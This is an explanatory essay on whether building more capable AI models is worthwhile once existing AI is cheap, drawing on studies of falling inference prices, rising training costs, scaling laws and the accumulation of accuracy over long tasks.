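# Whether to keep pushing AI capability once AI is cheap

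## What does the question ask?

The question is whether anyone should build AI models more capable than the ones companies already sell. Companies face this decision every few months. As of 2026, existing models can handle much daily work, such as drafting letters, summarising documents and fixing small software bugs, and the cheaper ones cost almost nothing per request. The next model will cost billions of dollars to develop, and it may be dangerous in ways that earlier models are not.

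A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that text well, and then usually trains it further on particular kinds of task. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model whenever somebody sends it a request. Models read and write in tokens, small units of text, code or images. Many customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pay by the token, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

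Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

### What a new model costs

The "billions" cover more than a single training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the economics of AI. By those estimates, the most expensive single run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

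Developers spend far more on the work around the final training run than on the run itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for things such as trial runs, artificially generated training data and basic research. The larger figure is the better guide to what a new model costs, since a developer learns how to do the final run from those experiments.

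Inference, by contrast, uses little electricity per request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that an average ChatGPT request used about 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about five thousandths of a cent. Chips and buildings add to the cost, but the price of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year, according to an earlier estimate by Altman that Willison (2025) quoted. These small costs still add up over many requests. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a figure that covers both training and running its models, the Hindustan Times reported.

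The slogan for this hope, "too cheap to meter", was used about electricity before it was used about AI. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, records that the head of one utility dismissed the idea as a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Altman wrote in 2025 that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". In March 2026, in remarks that Disconnect quoted, he repeated the aim, admitted that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy, and said that people would buy intelligence "on a meter".

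### Three kinds of progress, and one comparison

People use "progress" in AI to mean three different things. Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to check invoices. If a new model can carry out the whole audit, capability has risen. If the firm pays a tenth as much for the same invoice checks, the price of a fixed capability has fallen. If ten thousand other firms start checking invoices with AI, the technology has spread, which economists call diffusion.

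If work on harder tasks stopped, AI could still get cheaper and spread further, and it has a long way to spread. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), an opinion article, cites a survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. Yet the use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, stayed below 10 per cent in almost every function, and generative AI was used in only 5.7 per cent of working hours by August of that year. The article concludes that firms can benefit from the AI they already have without another large leap in capability. That is a fair reading, but low use has more than one possible cause. Some firms have been slow to reorganise their work. Others may have tried a model on the task that mattered to them and found that it failed, and they would gain from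 a better one.

The useful comparison is therefore a marginal one. It sets the extra benefit of the next step in capability, beyond what cheap existing AI will deliver anyway, against the extra cost and the extra risk of taking that step:

*extra benefit = (benefit with the new model and cheap AI) − (benefit with cheap AI alone)*

A step up in capability is worthwhile if its benefit beyond what cheap models would eventually provide exceeds the added cost plus the added expected harm. Suppose cheap models would save a hospital's doctors 100 hours of paperwork a week once the hospital had learned to use them, and a new model would save 110. The new model's added benefit is 10 hours a week. If it could also find a treatment that no cheap model would ever find, the full value of that treatment would count as added benefit.

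The same rule applies to harm. If criminals can already commit a certain fraud with a free model, that fraud does not count against the next model, but any worse fraud that the next model makes possible does. Frontier capabilities also tend to become cheap over time, so a new model's benefits and risks include those from years of later, cheaper use by many people, including some with bad intentions.

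A more expensive training run also has to produce greater capabilities to be worth the money. Lennart Heim, who then led work on computing policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Fortune (2024) that if a developer spends 1 per cent of GDP on one training run, the resulting capabilities "need to be quite good". Nobody is near that level of spending, but his point holds for smaller sums.

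### Worth to a company and worth to society

A new model can be a good investment for its maker and a bad one for everyone else, or the reverse. The company compares its expected revenue with its own costs. A full account for society would also count the benefits to users beyond what they pay and the harms to people who never bought anything.

Some forces make a model worth less to its maker than to society. Epoch AI points out that competitors who learn what worked at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The pioneer would then lose much of its return, while the public would get cheaper AI. Competition on price has a similar effect. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun to compete on cost, which may hurt their margins but is raising demand. In *As AI Gets Cheaper, the Real Business Opportunity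 Is Shifting*, Jarry (2026) expects more of the value to go to businesses that own the customer relationship and the data. If these were the only forces, companies would do too little frontier research.

Rivalry, by contrast, can give a company a strong private reason to build the next model whether or not the world is better off for it. If a slightly better model wins $1 billion of business from a competitor whose model served the same customers almost as well, the winner gains $1 billion in revenue, while society gains only the small difference in quality. Companies may also continue because they fear what happens if they stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI.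 On his reading, Anthropic also will not slow down alone, even though its chief executive has called for the whole industry to pace itself.

Profits are therefore weak evidence on the larger question. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Customers evidently find its models worth paying for, but these figures do not show how well they would have managed with something cheaper, or what risks Anthropic's work imposes on other people.

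### Raffel's argument from aviation

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel briefly compares language models to airliners in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026).

He took it from *Web Design*, a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski (2014). Airliners flew at about 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s, 333 in the 1930s and nearly 1,000 by the end of the 1950s, and in the 1960s almost everyone in the industry expected speeds to keep rising. Boeing put its best engineers on the 2707, a supersonic airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. A second-string team designed the 747 as a stopgap that would carry freight once passengers moved to supersonic jets.

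The 2707 never entered service. Concorde, its European rival, flew for about 25 years without displacing ordinary jets, and the modern Boeing 787 is slower than the 707 of the 1950s. Cegłowski says faster aircraft didn't take over because they cost more and more to design and operate, they produced sonic booms and damaged the ozone layer, and very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

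Raffel suspects that language models may follow a similar path. He grants that they might keep improving, perhaps to a superhuman level on most computer tasks, and that this forecast has some scientific basis in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's accuracy to the resources used to train it. But he objects that each further improvement requires an exponential increase in investment, and he cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. He argues that at some point the improvements will no longer justify the money or side effects such as energy use.

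He also doubts that more capability would bring much benefit where models already help. A person who wants a taco recipe, for example, doesn't need a model that can settle open conjectures in mathematics. He also cites a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, a frontier model from Anthropic, to fix a simple bug in a user interface. Fable built a custom framework for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and he suggests that in such cases extra capability mainly lets the user be lazy.

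Small models have been catching up with older large ones. Raffel points to reports that recent open-weight models, running on modest consumer hardware, are nearly as useful for programming as the closed frontier models of late 2025. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. He proposes that, instead of scaling further, researchers work on shrinking models that are already good enough and users build better systems around them.

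Raffel writes that training costs are growing about fivefold each year, but other measures show slower growth. Poleg charts a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in the cost of the most expensive single run, which is roughly a doubling each year. Total budgets have grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing at fourfold a year, though that includes serving customers. Costs are rising steeply on all of these measures, but when they become absurd depends heavily on which one is used.

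Some practical evidence supports his advice to build around cheaper models. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a benchmark of banking tasks and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% figure excludes the developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A bank can often check whether a transaction went through correctly, but a person who wants strategic advice has no such test.

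### Where aircraft and AI differ

Speed in an airliner is useful mainly for shortening the journey, which limits how much it can be worth. Lemire (2015) described a seven-hour flight to Europe that also took half an hour of travel to the airport and an hour and a half of waiting there. An aircraft twice as fast would cut his nine hours to five and a half, a saving of 39 per cent, and he would not pay a lot more for it. Many uses of AI are similar. If a model drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer then spends two hours checking it, a faster draft is worth very little.

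More capability, however, can make new things possible, whereas a faster jet only gets passengers to Tokyo sooner. A model that is too weak to find a proof or design a working drug may never do so, however cheaply it runs, although good tools and repeated attempts can narrow the gap. Altman's case for pushing capability further rests largely on such new uses. He expects AI to move from making diagnoses to developing cures, and he gives special weight to AI that speeds up AI research itself. Supersonic flight offered Boeing no comparable benefit, since a faster aircraft does not help engineers design the next one. Altman has a commercial interest in these forecasts, but if even a few of them are right, the analogy with aviation fails for the most valuable uses of AI.

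Raffel's question about "the majority of use cases" leaves out the possibility that a small number of hard requests account for most of the value. Most requests may well be closer to taco recipes than to open problems in mathematics, but one new treatment for a common disease could be worth more than a very large number of recipes.

The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* applies a well-known business theory, in which market leaders keep adding power for their most demanding customers until the product exceeds what ordinary buyers can use, and cheaper rivals win those buyers. Buyers' behaviour gives a partial test of whether AI has reached that stage. If it had done so for all uses, one would expect demand for the strongest models to stall. OpenAI's December 2026 study, *The demand for frontier intelligence*, found the opposite among the company's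 business users. Between April and November, weekly requests to its large reasoning models, which work through harder problems at greater length, rose 3.5 times per active user, while requests to all models rose 1.4 times.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, and we can't tell from a count of requests how many a cheaper model could have handled. Willison's two-line fix, for example, would have counted as demand for frontier models. OpenAI also found that departments whose tasks saw larger benchmark gains tended to increase their use of frontier models faster, but the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, which could easily be chance. The study is reasonable evidence that businesses want the strongest models, but much weaker evidence that their work requires them.

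Cegłowski's own talk offers a better warning about the phrase "good enough". He applied his parable to computers, and said in 2014 that the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people did not need it. He was largely right about web browsing, photographs and phone calls. But the most expensive AI training run at about that time cost less than $1 million, according to estimates that Poleg charts. Few people then saw AI as a reason to want more computing power, but they have since spent billions of dollars on computing power for it.

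## How cheap is AI becoming?

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Recent estimates of the decline range from about 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent a year, largely because researchers measured different things.

### Measuring the price of a fixed capability

The price per token is a poor guide to what a job will cost, because some models use several times as many tokens as others on the same work. It also doesn't reflect the progress made when a company releases a much better model at the old price, as often happens.

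Researchers can deal with both problems by holding performance fixed. They choose a benchmark and a score. For each model that reaches the score, they multiply the number of tokens it used by the price per token to get the cost of the work. Then they find the lowest cost at each date and calculate how quickly it has fallen.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) compare the cost of running models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. They estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, scored the same for about four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold fall in cost.

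### What the main studies found

That example is a steep one. It comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI study that tracked costs on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a price would fall about 47-fold in 18 months.

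*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Pplware's Portuguese article on the study, reports that costs fell by 50 to 52 per cent a quarter in mathematics and by 39 to 43 per cent in games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by an average of 66 per cent a quarter, slowing to 32 per cent after two years. Only three of the five benchmarks showed this slowdown.

Emberson and Roodman give several reasons for caution. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, scoring well on a test is not the same as doing useful work, and customers don't switch every time a cheaper model appears. The data also cover only three years. Epoch AI's chart covers five, but *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the values before 2023 are extrapolations.

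Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They combined Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used with archived prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted an equation to the models that offered the best value when they appeared:

*log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × (score) + c × (time)*

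Here c is the rate at which cost changes over time for models with the same score. Scores are converted to log-odds, so a gain from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 55.

The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points, and the margin of error is wide enough that the cost may not have fallen at all. This uncertainty matters because fixing bugs is much closer to paid work than answering exam questions is.

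How fast the price of AI falls depends heavily on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI had reported an even wider spread in 2025, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think those earlier figures were higher partly because Epoch AI measured the price per token, which leaves out the extra tokens that newer models use.

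*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index closer to those that statistical agencies publish. Zhu related the posted prices of about 500 models to their capability, as estimated from 64 benchmarks, and calculated how the price of a given capability changed each month, rather than following the cheapest model. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Models already on sale became only about 7 per cent cheaper each year, and the rest of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

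Zhu's figure is lower partly because it describes the whole market, while the other studies follow the best bargains. That can't fully explain the difference, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model with at least the median capability of January 2025, and its price per token fell by only about 37 per cent a year. That capability was modest by 2026, and modest levels seem to get cheaper more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found a 1.7-fold annual fall for low scores, which is about 41 per cent a year. Prices per token also leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens.

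Zhu's data can't settle the separate question of whether the price of a completed task has fallen. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the first version's finding about prices per task. Zhu had token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. The resulting estimates are so uncertain that they are consistent with either a steep rise or a steep fall, so they neither confirm nor undermine the 13-fold figure.

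The studies by Epoch AI and by Gundlach and colleagues are better guides to the price of a task, since both counted the tokens that models used. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, puts the fall in price at about 30-fold in a year but deserves less weight.

Suppose a task costs $1,000 today. The table shows its later cost on each estimate.

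| Estimate | Rate of fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman, average | 47% a quarter | $79 | $6 |
| Emberson and Roodman, newly reached performance | 66% a quarter | $13 | $0.18 |
| Emberson and Roodman, performance reached two years ago | 32% a quarter | $214 | $46 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold a year | $100 to $200 | $10 to $40 |
| Zhu, if the task always takes the same number of tokens | 40% a year | $600 | $360 |

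The 18-cent figure is unrealistic because the fast rate does not last for two years. If the rate fell steadily from 66 to 32 per cent, the task would cost roughly $30 after one year and $3 or $4 after two. Even these estimates assume that long, expensive tasks get cheaper as quickly as exam questions and puzzles, which nobody has shown.

Performance at or near the recent frontier seems to get about 5 to 13 times cheaper each year, while older capabilities seem to get cheaper much more slowly.

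### Why bills rise anyway

Buyers can pay less each year for the same task, but may pay more if they always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. They explain that if computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much of it, the best available answer costs ten times more.

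On many tasks, reasoning models do better the more intermediate steps they write out, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. The customer pays for the tokens in all those steps. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues link about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond to higher spending on running the models, but the share was much smaller in mathematics and programming.

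A low price per token can be misleading, because some models use more tokens than others on the same task. The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, half the price of Sol. But it uses about 48,000 tokens on a typical task, compared with Sol's 26,000, so a task costs 72 cents with Kimi K3 and 78 cents with Sol. These figures leave out the cost of input and rely partly on inferred token counts. A model that uses many tokens can still be cheap. In the same comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash used the most tokens of any model, about 78,000 per task, but cost only about 2 cents per task.

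With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charged 75 per cent less for storing text that the model will reuse. The cost per task on Artificial Analysis's tests still rose from $3.14 to $3.69, because the new model's answers and reasoning cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

People also use more AI when it gets cheaper. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year. If the price per token falls by 40 per cent while use grows 25-fold, the total bill rises 15-fold. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. The AI industry is spending roughly 2 per cent of GDP a year on the premise that businesses will either pay more for smarter models or use far more of them (Fortune, 2026).

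When a customer's bill grows because they are buying more AI or a better version, AI itself hasn't become more expensive. Developers' bills are rising too. An opinion column in the Hindustan Times cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold each year.

### Would prices keep falling if the frontier stood still?

AI prices have been falling because of better chips, better algorithms, competition between sellers, and small models that learn from larger ones. If companies stopped building more capable models but kept selling their current ones and trying to make them cheaper, some of these factors would keep pushing prices down for much longer than others.

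Chips would probably keep improving for many years, though slowly. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a similar rate, with AI chips' performance per dollar doubling about every two years. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 chip from 2016. At 30 per cent a year, better chips alone would take about seven years to produce the 13-fold fall that Emberson and Roodman found in one year.

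That may understate how much chips contribute, because running models depends on memory and connections between chips as well as on raw calculation. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chipmakers can make this kind of progress without new frontier models, but they would have less to spend on the next generation of chips if a halt caused orders to collapse.

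Better algorithms have lowered the cost of AI more than cheaper chips have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the contribution of algorithms from the prices of open-weight models. Rival sellers can offer the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of the computing, and a fall in price mostly reflects better technology. Costs for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year, of which they attribute about 3-fold a year to algorithms after allowing for cheaper chips.

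"Algorithms" here covers everything that chips and competition don't explain. It includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from millions of worked answers that would have been very expensive to collect from people. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it published several small models trained on answers from its much larger R1.

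Distillation depends on frontier research to produce the teacher model. If that research halted, developers could still train better students from existing teachers for some time. The gains would shrink as the students caught up, because copying a teacher's answers is a poor way to surpass it. Nobody has measured how long catching up would take. In the GPQA example, a cheap model matched o3 in under 18 months, though not through distillation alone, so two or three years seems a plausible guess for how long students would take to match today's frontier models.

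Other work on algorithms could continue for longer, but it is hard to separate from frontier research. A method that lets a small model match last year's large one will often improve large models too, so somebody could use it to push capability further. Ending the search for such methods to prevent this would also remove one of the main causes of falling prices.

Competition can remove a seller's profit margin, but after that, prices can keep falling only if the cost of running the model falls. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A company can't make many cuts of that size without cheaper technology. Some prices may already be below cost, in which case they could rise again when investors want a return.

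Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open ones. They found that costs for all models together fell only about 1.2 times as fast as for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, but 2.5 times as fast in mathematics. The gap between these results shows how rough the method is.

A halt to advancing AI capability would probably make competition fiercer for a while. The gap between the top models is already shrinking, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute* (2026) attributes some of the recent fall in prices to fiercer competition and openly available Chinese models.

 

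Open-weight models determine how fast that competition moves. They trail the best closed models by a few months to a year, according to the figure that Gundlach and colleagues cite. In August 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, close to the 61 of the leader, Claude Opus 5, according to The Brooks Review. Points don't convert neatly into months, and a model can do better on tests than in use. Even so, if the frontier stopped advancing, open-weight models would probably match most of its performance within about a year. Any hosting company could then sell that performance at close to the cost of computing.

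Zhu's index also suggests that falling prices depend more on new models being released than on advances at the frontier. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025. Zhu attributes 43 per cent of the September drop to GPT-5 nano and 21 per cent to GPT-5 mini, both cheap versions of a larger model. Companies could keep releasing models like these during a halt, although the new models might have no stronger model to learn from.

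But if models stopped reaching new levels of performance, the fastest price falls would end. Emberson and Roodman found that prices fell fastest just after a model reached a new level, perhaps because the first seller can charge a premium until rivals catch up, though they did not test that explanation. As the existing levels got older, the average price fall would slow from 47 per cent a quarter towards 32 per cent or less. Even 32 per cent a quarter would cut prices nearly fivefold each year, but that rate comes from a period when new frontier models kept arriving, so prices would probably fall more slowly without them.

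Separating the gains from chips and algorithms gives a similar range. If both kept improving at the rates that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a $1,000 task would cost about $54 after two years, or $490 if only chips improved. Prices will most likely fall several-fold a year for the first two or three years, while open-weight models catch up and developers get what they can from distillation. After that, they will probably fall more slowly, at a rate that depends on how much research into algorithms continues.

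## Does scaling bring diminishing returns?

Existing AI gets cheaper every year, but improving on the best models costs more and more. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the computation used to create a model, removes less error than the one before. Even so, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than before. Companies have raised their spending fast enough to offset the diminishing returns and have found new ways to use computing power. A small drop in errors can also make a model much more useful.

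### What the scaling law measures

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text: the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law:

*L = A·C^(−α) + L0*

L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word a stranger will write. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error, which more compute can remove. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

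*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling exponent of α = 0.155, taken from earlier research. With that exponent, ten times the compute leaves about 70 per cent of the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70). The first tenfold increase therefore removes about 30 per cent of the original reducible error, the second about 21 per cent and the third about 15 per cent.

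With α at 0.155, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 87, times the compute. Using the same chips and methods, a developer starting with a $1 million training run would have to pay $87 million to halve the error and more than $7.5 billion to halve it again. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, a single halving would take about 190,000 times the compute.

### Why small budgets might catch up

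Gundlach and colleagues use the scaling law to ask whether a large developer can keep its lead over a small one. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. The small developer spends $1,000 on a new model every year, while the large one multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year, roughly as the largest developers did between 2010 and 2022.

Both benefit from progress that neither has to pay for in this model. Chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation go 2.8 times as far. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year on a flat budget, while the leader's grows about 14-fold. The gap in loss after t years is:

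*gap = A·(3.92^t · C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t · C0)^(−α)*

C0 is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start. Putting in the numbers gives these results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's reducible error | Small developer's reducible error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
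| 10 | $336 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because it removes error faster. After a few years it has little reducible error left, while the small developer still has plenty and keeps removing it. The gap between them peaks after ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57) years, or about 3.3. By the tenth year the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the small developer, but its advantage is less than half of what it was at the peak.

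People who only want to run models may catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can afford to run grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger would normally take about 100 times as much compute to train, so cheaper inference lets users run models that were far more expensive to train. This advantage stops growing once users can afford to run the best model available.

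The evidence for this convergence is mixed. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best have moved much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Gundlach and colleagues lacked good data on training budgets, so they used the size of open-weight models as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap has stayed the same or widened.

Their model also assumes that every developer trains models on the same fixed body of human text. They say they are uncertain about their conclusion when developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, or synthetic data, which AI models generate. In those cases, more compute can teach a model new skills as well as bring it closer to existing human text. Reinforcement learning has become central to frontier models since late 2024, so the exception covers much of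 what leading developers now do.

A tiny difference in average loss can correspond to a large difference in ability, even with ordinary text. Few tokens on the internet depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those few. Gundlach and colleagues also mention competitive settings, where a slight edge may be enough to win most of the time.

The small developer's progress depends heavily on algorithms that someone else may have paid to discover. If only chips improved, the widest gap under the same formula would be about eight years instead of 3.3. Diminishing returns therefore help followers catch up mainly while research into better methods continues.

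### How small gains in accuracy add up

The main reply to the claim of diminishing returns is that loss and accuracy on short questions understate how useful an improvement can be. Many valuable jobs require a long series of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore:

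*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has even odds of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has even odds of completing about 693. The improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, where it adds less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete jobs about ten times as long.

The effect is much weaker for models that often fail. Raising accuracy per step from 50 to 60 per cent extends the length of task a model has an even chance of completing from one step to about 1.4. Once accuracy is high, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

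This compounding does not by itself cancel the scaling law's diminishing returns. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible error in the formula, ten times the compute would leave 70 per cent of the errors, and the model could complete tasks only about 1.4 times as long. Doubling the length would take 87 times the compute. But nobody has shown that the two kinds of error fall together, and errors on the steps that matter may fall much faster than average loss.

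Sinha and colleagues then tested how many steps real models could complete in a task where each step was very easy. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

They first tested seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, telling them to answer without working through the problem in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. With a constant 99 per cent accuracy on each turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

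Sinha and colleagues found that larger models lasted for many more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink. This is encouraging for scaling, but they tested only three or four sizes in each model family and declined to fit a scaling law to so few points.

The models fell short of the simple formula partly because their accuracy declined as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models handled long histories better, but earlier errors still led them to make new ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem.

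In a final test, Sinha and colleagues gave frontier models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six.

These results show that a model with little room to improve on a short test can still have a lot to gain on a longer one, but they don't show that the extra length is worth paying for. An ordinary computer program could add the numbers perfectly at almost no cost. In much real work, a person or a program can also catch a mistake before it ruins the later steps. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

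Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, fitted a curve to the effect of model size. They tested five DeepSeek models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four simple tasks of adjustable length. When the task was adding up a list of numbers, the typical length a model could handle rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest.

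Doubling the number of parameters multiplied that length by about 1.6. Returns therefore diminished, but much less than in the formula for loss. However, larger models did not solve problems in fewer tokens, and each token from a larger model generally costs more. All five models came from one family and learned from the outputs of a stronger model, so the same curve may not apply to frontier models.

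### What has happened at the frontier

Researchers can also compare the compute and money developers put in with how quickly their best models have improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year. Costs are growing more slowly than compute because chips keep improving, with performance per dollar rising about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

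Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to track capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at about 162, with a 90 per cent interval of 159 to 166.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. Models that do not reason at length before answering have gained only about 6. The overall pace rose because developers found another way to turn compute into better answers. If scaling had simply reached a limit, the pace should have fallen.

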